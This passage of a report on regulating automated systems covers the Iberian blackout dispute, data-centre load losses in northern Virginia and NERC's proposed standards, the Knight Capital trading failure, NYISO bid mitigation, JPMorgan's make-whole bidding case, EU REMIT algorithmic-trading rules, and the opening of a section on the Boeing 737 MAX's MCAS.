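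Responsibility can also be unclear when producers share equipment. Several producers often use the same transformer and line to reach the transmission grid, and a single trip there disconnects all of them. In March, CNMC (2026) called for a clear definition of responsibilities for such connections. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, also pointed to shared substations that tripped on overvoltage.

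By penalising the breach instead of the blackout, CNMC can still deter bad settings, but its fines bear little relation to the damage. The oil company Repsol announced a €175 million claim, nearly three times the largest fine Red Eléctrica could face. Moeve, another oil company, announced a €50 million claim, and the insurers Mapfre and Occident also planned to seek compensation. González noted that the companies' problem was working out whom to sue.

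### The operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica blames the generators. In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that plants with a duty to regulate voltage had not absorbed reactive power as required. It had planned the day assuming they would. It added that its reactors had worked correctly but that fixed equipment of this kind could not replace the missing response from generators. After the panel reported, the company declared that it "did not fail" and that the findings showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) also pointed to one plant that people at a meeting soon after power returned were already describing as the origin of the blackout.

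According to the generators, as summarised in apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*, Red Eléctrica ordered too little voltage-control capacity, distributed it badly and failed to use the resources it had, although voltage fluctuations were visible beforehand. Iberdrola said none of its penalty cases related to the events that led to the blackout, and Naturgy said the same about its 11 cases.

The panel's evidence supports part of each account. Some generators did underperform, as Red Eléctrica maintains. But they had fallen short before, so the operator had reason to doubt its assumption that every plant would deliver, and the reactors were its own equipment. *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026) reported that the panel also criticised the monitoring of grid operators such as Red Eléctrica, because nobody identified a risk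 even as voltages neared critical levels.

The two sides also disagree about what the rules required. Red Eléctrica reads the voltage procedure as requiring generators to respond dynamically, while the panel found that it did not specify any dynamic behaviour. The regulator could hardly fine a company for responding too slowly if the procedure set no required response time, so the outcome of some cases may depend on this point. Red Eléctrica has asked CNMC to close the case against it, alleging that the regulator has a conflict of interest.

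### What has changed

The quickest change was in daily operation. Redeia (2026), Red Eléctrica's parent company, told shareholders that it would keep running the grid in a "reinforced" way until the approved measures were in place and it could be more certain that everyone was following the rules. Reinforced operation relies more on gas plants, which can absorb reactive power as the voltage changes. This control in advance is expensive, but it did not have to wait for an investigation or a new standard.

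Running the grid cautiously may also have cost Red Eléctrica money. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (November 2026) reported that CNMC had cut the operator's 2025 incentive payment by 84% because of the extra gas used to stabilise the grid and errors in its forecasts. This cut was separate from the blackout cases. Regulators have good reason to limit the cost of running a grid, but an operator has less incentive to be cautious if caution reduces its income.

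Permanent changes have taken longer. EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a June briefing, explained that Spain had long required renewable plants to control voltage but had not used the requirement. EPRI expected the service to start in late 2025. Red Eléctrica said in March 2026 that Spain had carried out or was carrying out many of the panel's recommendations, but Redeia's remarks to shareholders that year show that some approved measures were still pending. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) contains further proposals, but CNMC's president told parliament they were advisory, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026). They will not be binding until the government or the regulator turns them into rules.

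## Data centres that disconnect themselves from the grid

In Spain, the machines that disconnected belonged mostly to power companies, which a regulator could investigate and fine, but in northern Virginia they belong to customers. Data centres there have backup-power systems that take over when the grid's voltage dips, to keep the computers running. These systems took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid on 10 July 2024 and nearly 3,900 MW on 22 July 2026. The data centres breached no reliability standard on either day, because none applied to them.

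### How a data centre leaves the grid

The 2024 event began at about 19:00, when a lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to earth, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays isolated it in 42 milliseconds. Most faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves, so lines usually try to reconnect automatically. The controls on this line tried three times at each end, and every attempt failed because the short circuit was still there. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, records six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

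Dips like these can crash servers and stop the cooling equipment. Data centres therefore install uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to stored energy almost instantly. The supplies differ in how they give the load back to the grid:

| Backup system | Response to a voltage dip | When the grid gets the load back |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries, in large units of 2–5 MW or small ones of 3–4 kW in each rack of servers | The batteries take over at once | Automatically, soon after the voltage recovers |
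| Flywheel and diesel engine | The flywheel supplies power while the engine starts | Usually when staff switch the load back by hand |
| Batteries with a counting rule | After a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, the whole site moves to backup power | When staff switch the load back by hand |

The counting rule explains most of the loss in 2024. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

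The rule is sensible for a single building. Batteries last only a short time, and repeated dips may mean a longer outage is coming, so the site is safer on its own generators. But one line with a permanent fault can cause three dips by itself, and every nearby site with the same rule then reaches its limit at the same moment. Some of the South Australian wind turbines had a similar rule.

Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, gave a personal view in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), blaming a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, the utility's reconnection sequence and the data centre's count. Companies also reuse designs across campuses, so their sites tend to react alike.

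### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

When a lot of demand suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce more power than anyone is using. The surplus speeds them up and raises the grid's frequency. Control systems then reduce the generators' output, but a plant already running at its minimum cannot go lower without shutting down. Voltage also rises, as it did on Spain's lightly loaded lines.

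In 2024 frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring it down. NERC judged neither level dangerous. It was more worried about the size of future losses of demand, because planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not for an equally large drop in demand.

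The effect on frequency is modest because the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, is large. If the frequency started at 60 hertz both times, it rose by about 0.03 hertz for each 1,000 MW of load lost in 2024 and by slightly less in 2026. The voltage rise is probably the more immediate danger. It is greatest where the load disconnected, and it can push more data centres onto backup power, which raises the voltage further.

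Reconnecting can also cause trouble. If 1,000 MW reconnects at once, generators immediately have to supply that much more power. NERC advised grid operators to agree in advance with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

### The event of 22 July 2026

The larger event happened in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale power markets in 13 states and Washington, D.C. At 07:56 a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line owned by Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia. According to PJM and Dominion's preliminary findings, presented in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the sleeve had apparently overheated because of badly tightened bolts.

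| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end tries to reconnect and trips |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drop 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end tries for the last time and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drop another 1,099 MW |
| 07:57:40 to 07:59:55 | Three capacitor banks disconnect and two reactors connect, which lowers the voltage |
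| 08:06 | PJM's supply and demand are back within limits |

In about a minute, demand in Dominion's zone fell 22%, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. The loss equalled about 60% of the combined record demand of the two data-centre clusters in northern Virginia. Across PJM, demand fell 3.8% and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, McLaughlin (2026) reported that day in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. The grid as a whole stayed stable, and the data centres returned within 30 minutes.

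PJM and Dominion have not said whether the counting rule was responsible again. The line caused four voltage dips in about 21 seconds before the first loss, so any site set to disconnect after three dips would have done so by then. PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage that followed the first. But the second loss also came ten seconds after the line's last attempt to reconnect, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

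The 2026 loss was about two and a half times as large as the 2024 loss. Northern Virginia's data centres had also grown in those two years, so the larger loss does not prove that the settings had become worse. But it suggests that publishing the cause did not lead enough owners to change their settings.

### No standard to breach

The companies that NERC regulates seem to have met its standards, so an audit could have found nothing wrong. Dominion's relays cleared each fault in two to three cycles, and none misoperated. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30.

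The data centres were not on NERC's compliance registry, and in April 2026 NERC still described the owners of such loads as "currently not registered" (NERC, 2026). According to the trade magazine POWER, regulators had treated them mainly as ordinary customers. The owners therefore faced no NERC audits and had no duty to report problems. The standard that requires owners to review each relay operation did not cover their equipment either. NERC learned about the counting rule because data-centre owners agreed to discuss it.

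In Shavell's formula for deterrence, this means the probability of a penalty was zero, so no increase in the maximum fine could have changed the owners' calculation. Savalia explains that, from the owners' point of view, moving to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Other people bear the cost to the grid.

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over the users of the bulk grid as well as its owners and operators, so Congress did not create this gap. But NERC's registry had no category for large computing customers. Utilities could also have written requirements into their connection agreements. After its first alert, NERC found that the companies running the grid lacked adequate procedures for these loads, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* (2026).

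### From incident review to proposed rule

| Date | Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2025 | NERC publishes its incident review and asks whether large loads should register | Nobody |
| September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert with five main recommendations | Grid companies, which had to report by 28 January 2026 |
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert, its highest level, with seven "essential actions" | Grid companies, which had to respond by 3 August |
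| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards and registration rules | NERC, by 31 December |
| October 2026 | The proposed standards pass their final ballot | NERC's board, which had to approve them before filing |
| November 2026 | NERC and PJM file separate proposals | FERC, which must approve or reject them |

Both alerts went to transmission owners, planners and grid operators (PJM, 2025; NERC, 2026). These companies had to obtain information from customers over whom NERC had no direct authority. In the Level 3 alert, NERC told them to find out how each facility's protection responds to a disturbance, how fast its demand can change and what backup equipment it has.

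NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it (77%) would behave during a disturbance. AEMO's models of the South Australian wind farms had the same weakness.

FERC decided that voluntary progress was too uncertain. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made NERC's own schedule mandatory. The order came two years and six days after the first event, and six days before the record loss in Virginia. It covers "computational loads", meaning the demand of servers, storage and networking equipment, so it applies to cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres. It also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

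The 2024 event revealed the problem without a blackout, and NERC explained it within six months. NERC then took longer to move from advice to alerts and then to standards. Solar and wind farms had gone through the same stages. PJM says it adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, after their inverters had disconnected during minor disturbances. Savalia points out that those plants ended up under mandatory standards, and expects the same for data centres.

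### What the proposed rules require

A first draft of the registration rules, in April 2026, covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*). In August NERC raised the thresholds and split the category into one for owners and one for operators (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The version that went through the October ballot applies to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

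The higher threshold spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt forty sites of 40 MW each from registering. Together they would add up to 1,600 MW, more than the grid lost in 2024.

There are three new standards, and NERC (2026) also proposes changes to two existing ones on connecting facilities to the grid:

- CLO-001 deals with connection, studies and the data that planners need to model a site, including how it trips, rides through a disturbance and recovers.
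- CLO-002 deals with operating data and communication between the site and the grid's operators.
- CLO-003 deals with coordinating protection settings and recording disturbances. According to Texas RE, it borrows language from existing standards on those subjects.

These standards would give auditors something to check. A company that withheld its settings, for example, could face the same process of reports, mitigation and possible fines as a power company. But the first phase sets no minimum for ride-through. A site could comply and still disconnect from the grid on the third dip, unless the coordination work under CLO-003 leads its owner to change the counting rule.

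NERC (2026) said in August that it left out technical details because they were still changing and might differ between regions. Its working group has drafted a minimum ride-through level, and PJM expects NERC to include one in its standards in 2027. The delay is understandable, since a badly chosen minimum could be hard to correct once companies have bought equipment to meet it.

The first three standards will become enforceable only after FERC approves them and their implementation periods have run. Patel (2026) reported on 2 December in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC had submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

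PJM is seeking its own requirements ahead of NERC's second phase. At a meeting in August, its head of system operations, David Souder, argued that requirements have to be in place before a load connects, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, starting on 16 January 2027. A new site would have to show that it complies before it could connect and operate. An existing site would have one year from the start date or from the beginning of its commercial operation, whichever is later. If FERC agrees, most existing sites would have to comply by January 2028, three and a half years after the first event.

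The proposal that PJM (2026) set out in September also covers how quickly a site must resume drawing power after a fault. PJM maintains that the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. This seems plausible, since ride-through rules address voltage dips of a few cycles, but nobody has tested the claim against the settings at the sites that disconnected.

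Texas acted first. Its utility commission approved ride-through requirements for large electronic loads on 9 July 2026, effective 1 August. A NERC review of cryptocurrency mines in Texas covered 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025, in which some mines dropped as much as 95% of their demand within milliseconds of a fault.

### The industry's objections

Data-centre companies object partly to the cost. Savalia, who supports ride-through, says the costs include fault recorders, tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, and firmware that its makers never designed for this kind of adjustment. Some sites would need design changes that take several years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. PJM's one-year deadline for existing sites would be hard to meet in those cases. A regulator can enforce a rule on a new site simply by refusing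 to connect it, but has a harder choice when a running data centre cannot comply.

The second worry is that riding through a voltage dip will expose expensive computers to bad power. The risk depends largely on what the rule requires. Servers can run on batteries during a dip while the site stays connected, as long as the site resumes drawing power from the grid soon afterwards. Conference slides that NERC (2026) circulated in March describe a backup-power unit designed to stay connected as long as possible. Even when the voltage falls below 15% of normal, the unit tolerates the dip for 250 milliseconds before switching fully to batteries. Once the voltage has been stable for one second, it returns the load to the grid over about ten seconds.

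Every dip in 2024 lasted 66 milliseconds or less and was shallower than that, so a unit like this would probably have stayed connected. Cooling equipment is a harder case, because it is also sensitive to voltage.

NERC suggested that utilities also consider data centres when they decide how many times to try reconnecting a faulted line. Fewer attempts would mean fewer dips, although lines with brief faults might then stay out of service more often. Savalia asks utilities to tell data centres the reconnection sequence on nearby lines, because nobody can sensibly choose how many dips should trigger a disconnection without knowing that sequence.

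Savalia also argues that owners who keep their settings private may do worse than those who share them. When planners in Texas doubt a site's trip settings, the grid operator's guidance is to assume that the site will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and will not reconnect during the simulation. If the owner documents better performance, the model reflects it.

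The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one industry. It asked NERC to recognise the technical limits of data-centre equipment and the essential role of data centres. The objection has some merit, because NERC's own incident review mentions similar incidents caused by oil and gas loads, which the definition of a computational load leaves out. But wind and solar plants also have to ride through disturbances, and few other customers cluster as data centres do in northern Virginia. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030.

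The objection has already succeeded in a different dispute. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have let large loads connect without matching new generating capacity if they agreed to reduce their use before grid emergencies. FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. PJM's ride-through proposal is closer to FERC's responsibility for reliability because it concerns how a site behaves during a fault, but it also creates a separate class of customer.

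## Trading algorithms in share and electricity markets

On 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in one morning. Since 2011, a federal rule had required brokers to block such orders automatically before they reached an exchange. More than a year later, regulators penalised Knight for breaking that rule.

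### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

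Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. The function counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

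A technician copied the new code to the router's servers over several days and missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled. From 212 customer orders the router generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

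Staff had chances to prevent or limit this. From 8:01 that morning an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw huge positions building up and looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg as well.

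Knight's staff had 45 minutes, easily enough time to disconnect a router, but had no procedure for deciding when to do it.

### The market access rule

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Two of its requirements are runtime checks. The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, and they must block erroneous orders, such as those with an unreasonable price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker sets its own limits, reviews its controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply.

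| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| An automatic block at a preset capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no link to anything that could stop an order |
| An automatic block on erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but nothing that compared the orders leaving it with those going in |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls worked | Reviews that never considered a fault in the router |
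| A chief executive's certificate that the controls complied | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight capped the price of some orders at 9.5% from the best market price, but the cap did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this type. Its main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after trades had been made. The tool gave no automatic warnings, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

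A functioning capital limit would have stopped the router much sooner. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a second. That limit may have been too tight for an account that also held other positions, but the unwanted positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds.

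The SEC's rule required controls in advance, but nobody outside Knight had to confirm that they were in place. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm met the rule. That October, a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

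In October 2013, 441 days after the incident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software procedures and capital limits.

The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. In standard deterrence theory, a firm that bears most of the cost of its own mistake has plenty of reason to avoid it. That incentive failed here because nobody at the company had identified the danger, much as at the Snowtown 2 wind farm. Knight's breach had begun by 14 July 2011, more than a year before the loss, so an examiner might have exposed it in time by asking for proof that the $2 million limit could block an order.

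### Replacing a bid before it sets the price

In some electricity markets, the operator runs the check instead of relying on each trader to install it. Generators submit bids, the operator's software accepts the cheapest ones it can use, and the last megawatt needed sets the price for everyone in the area. When the transmission lines into a city are full, one company may own the only plants that can supply that last megawatt, and it could ask for almost any price.

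New York's grid operator, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), limits this with two tests, set out in its *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*. Both depend on a reference level, an estimate of what a plant would bid if it faced competition. NYISO's preferred method is to take the mean or median, whichever is lower, of the plant's accepted bids in competitive periods over the previous 90 days and adjust it for changes in fuel prices.

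NYISO replaces a bid only if it fails both a conduct test and an impact test. A bid fails the conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by 300% or by $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), whichever is lower, though energy bids under $25 always pass. For the impact test, the software calculates prices with and without the bid, and the bid fails if it raises the price by 200% or $100, whichever is lower.

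Suppose a gas plant in New York City has a reference level of $40 and bids $180 in the real-time market on an evening when the transmission lines into the city are full. This example uses invented prices and NYISO's thresholds.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct test | 300% of $40 is $120, so the $100 limit applies, and the highest bid that passes is $140 | $180 fails |
| Impact test | The city's price is $170 with the bid and $60 with the reference level. 200% of $60 is $120, so the $100 limit applies | A rise of $110 fails |
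| Replacement | The software substitutes $40 for $180 | The price is $60 |

If customers in the city were using 5,000 MW, the original bid would have cost them an extra $550,000 in an hour. They never pay this extra amount, and nobody has to prove that the plant's owner intended harm.

A bid of $130 would pass the first test with these thresholds but could still fail in New York City, where the lines are often full. In such areas, NYISO also calculates a second threshold from the average price and the number of congested hours over the past year, and uses the lower of the two in real time. The software applies both tests automatically in these areas. Elsewhere, NYISO generally consults the owner before it steps in.

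The reference level can be wrong, for example when the price of gas jumps overnight. Owners can submit a new fuel price with their bid, and if NYISO does not check it in time and it proves accurate, NYISO restores the original bid and recalculates what it owes the plant. Owners who repeatedly submit inflated fuel prices lose this option for 30 days the first time, 60 the second and 120 after that. An older version of NYISO's tariff also bars automatic bid replacement if it would raise the average day-ahead price over the whole day. According to RTO Insider's *NYISO*, the tool has had at least one software fault, though the operator judged the cost negligible.

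### JPMorgan and the make-whole payments

JPMorgan acquired the right to sell power from several old gas plants when it bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants were expensive to run and usually could not compete, but between September 2010 and November 2012 a team in Houston made them profitable through 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the strategies in detail.

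The strategies relied on make-whole payments, which are meant to protect generators. If the market software schedules a plant to run and the market price does not cover the plant's bid, the grid operator pays the difference. California let plants bid up to twice their estimated costs for the lowest output at which they could run. In the first strategy, JPMorgan bid about $90 per MWh for that minimum output, when market prices averaged $30 to $35. For any output above the minimum it bid minus $30, in effect offering to pay California to take the power.

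Together the two bids looked cheap, so the software selected the plants a day ahead. On the day, the real-time market often reduced them to minimum output, and California owed JPMorgan the full $90 on top of market revenue. On 22 September 2010 one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

| Date | What happened |
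|---|---|
| September 2010 | JPMorgan begins the first strategy |
| January 2011 | California's grid operator detects the bidding |
| March 2011 | The operator asks FERC to change the payment rule |
| August 2011 | FERC orders a formal investigation |
| March to November 2012 | JPMorgan uses new strategies in California |
| October 2012 | FERC orders a second investigation |
| April 2013 | FERC suspends JPMorgan's right to sell at market prices for six months |
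| July 2013 | JPMorgan settles for $410 million |

The date of detection comes from Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*. Market monitors, the grid operators' staff who look for suspicious bidding, found the scheme and referred it to FERC. Before the investigation ended, the operators asked FERC for five rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC let each take effect on the filing date or another early date. One of the changes blocked the first strategy within months.

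JPMorgan then found other ways to collect the payments, and it began 10 of the 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were investigating. In one of them, it bid low for the last hours of a day so that the software switched its plants on. It then asked $999 per MWh for the first two hours of the next day, when the plants were still winding down and the market price was about $12.

New York's thresholds would have caught only some of this. In the Midwest, JPMorgan raised one plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20. A human operator there noticed and overrode the software, which saved about $2.5 million. New York's conduct test would have flagged the change, because its threshold is an increase of three hours. But the $90 bid that started this was only $45 above the plant's estimated cost. If New York had used that cost as the reference level, the bid would have passed the ordinary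 conduct test, and only the stricter threshold for congested areas might have stopped it.

Unlike a relay, a trader may look for loopholes in the rules. FERC made this argument for its broad ban on manipulation, pointing out that no list of forbidden conduct could be complete. Bid limits can stop the tricks that their designers anticipated, but a regulator needs the power to investigate and punish others after the fact.

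Of the $410 million, $285 million was a civil penalty and $125 million was profit that JPMorgan gave up. California received $124 million of that profit and the Midwest received $1 million. FERC sent the money to "current" ratepayers, so it went to people who had just arrived but not to customers who had overpaid in 2010 and then left the state.

Enforcement after the fact can take much longer than it did with JPMorgan. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient, which sold energy savings into the capacity markets, to pay a $722 million penalty and give up about $410 million for what Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Landmark Enforcement Order in American Efficient* (2026) calls a decade-long scheme. FERC's ability to collect large penalties has also become less certain since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Jarkesy* decision, which limited regulators' use of their own judges to impose fines for fraud.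 One company accused of manipulation has since settled for $5 million, far less than FERC first sought, according to A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision*.

### The European rules on trading programs

The European Union's law against manipulation and insider trading in wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, dates from 2011. A revision in 2024 added Article 5a, on algorithmic trading. It covers programs that decide the terms of an order with little or no human involvement, and it places three duties on the companies that use them:

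- Controls: a company needs systems that can cope with the volume of trading, have suitable thresholds and limits, and prevent erroneous orders or anything else that could disrupt the market (Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024) reproduces the text).
- Notification: it must tell its national regulator and the EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, that it trades this way. This duty began on 7 May 2024, and an open letter from ACER gives examples of which programs count.
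- Records: the regulator can ask about a company's strategies, limits and tests, and the company must keep records good enough for the regulator to check that it complies.

Article 5a requires notification rather than approval, so a company can run its program without waiting for an answer. Like the market access rule, it also lets the company set its own numerical limits. According to Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, Article 5a was modelled on the equivalent article in the EU's financial markets directive. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has issued a briefing to help national authorities supervise trading programs under that directive, drawing on a 2024 review of how firms check orders before sending them. Energy regulators could use much of that briefing.

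Energy regulators also have their own guidance. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) confirmed that edition 6.1 of its general guidance still applied, and reported that new reporting rules for traders had come into force on 29 April 2026. That month, the power exchange Nord Pool added a section on erroneous orders to its advice for traders, the *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026). In August, ACER (2026) described how it was adapting its surveillance to trading programs. According to Bulusu (2026), in *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets*, the agency argued that enforcement has to keep up with the speed and scale of trading.

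Enforcement after the fact will be hard. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2025) reported that the agency collected about 2.8 billion records of orders and trades in 2021 and nearly 12 billion in 2024, partly because of algorithmic trading. The agency had 453 possible breaches under review at the end of both March and June 2026. Exchanges and brokers are sending more reports of suspicious orders, and ACER (2026) found that national regulators were short of staff and constrained by legal time limits.

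Recent fines have varied widely in size. Energi Danmark, a Danish power trader, agreed to pay 380,000 kroner (about €51,000) for manipulating the Nordic market, according to GRIP's *Energi Danmark fined for manipulating the Nordic electricity market*. The regulator's report dates from March 2024, a year before the fine (ACER, *REMIT breach*, 2025). ACER's *REMIT breaches* reports that Spain's CNMC fined Gesternova €6 million and Axpo Iberia €1.5 million over trading in the last three months of 2022. In August 2026, Italy's regulator fined a company €5 million (Aviv, 2026), and ACER reported a Hungarian fine against Hungaro Energy for manipulating the gas market.

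These cases concern manipulation, which REMIT has banned since 2011 whether a person or a program places the orders. They provide little evidence of whether companies have installed the controls that Article 5a requires. A regulator could check this without waiting for an erroneous order, by asking to see the limits and the test results.

### Undoing a trade and undoing a blackout

A share trade is at first only a record. Until the shares and money change hands, which in 2012 happened three business days later, an exchange can cancel the trade and leave everyone roughly where they started. Electricity markets also correct payments long after the power has flowed, so NYISO can restore a bid that it replaced by mistake. But correcting payments cannot supply the electricity that South Australia lacked on the night of 28 September 2016.

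Stopping also does less harm in a financial market than in a power grid. If a limit wrongly blocks an order, the trader loses a deal but can try again. It therefore makes sense to set trading limits tightly, whereas a tight setting on a relay or a wind turbine can make a disturbance worse.

But cancelling a trade can also harm the other party. Someone who sold shares to Knight at a good price may have spent the money on other shares within seconds, and would still hold those shares if the sale were cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight's other trades stood. The harm also extended to people who had never dealt with Knight. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices, and some of them lost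 money while others gained.

A company can also repay losses only if it has the money. Knight was short of capital after its loss and merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the next year. If it had collapsed while owing billions of dollars for shares, its trading partners could have lost money as well. The SEC wrote the market access rule partly to protect the financial system from that risk.

In electricity markets, bids help determine which power plants run, so a market offence can have physical effects. FERC's enforcement staff found that JPMorgan's artificially low bids had displaced other generators, and a settlement cannot change which plants burned fuel in 2011. Under NYISO's tariff, the operator must report some errors in its reference levels because they affect prices in ways it cannot correct.

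One JPMorgan strategy came closer to affecting the reliability of the grid. For nine days in April 2011, the bank sold California reserve services, which the grid operator uses to keep supply and demand in balance. It then bid so high in the real-time market that the software turned its plants down to minimum output, too low to provide the services it had sold. Dispatchers had to manually order the plants to raise their output, at a price of $999 per MWh. JPMorgan could repay the money two years later, but if California had needed those reserves before the dispatchers acted, the plants could not have supplied them.

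## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function approved in advance

No outside body had checked the turbine settings at Snowtown 2 or the order limits at Knight Capital before they failed. The Boeing 737 MAX, in contrast, could not carry passengers until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it on 8 March 2017, after about five years of development. By 10 March 2019, an automatic function called MCAS had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

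### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already at a steep angle to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

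An MCAS command could last about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To disable it completely, they had to use two cutout switches, which also cut power to their own electric stabiliser controls, so they then had to move the stabiliser by hand.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. A faulty sensor could therefore make it push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. This happened on three flights. The table draws on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

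| Flight | Difference between the sensors | Automatic nose-down commands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20 degrees | Several | The crew used the cutout switches and landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 (same aircraft) | About 20 degrees | More than 20 | The crew reversed most of them but not the last few; 189 people died |
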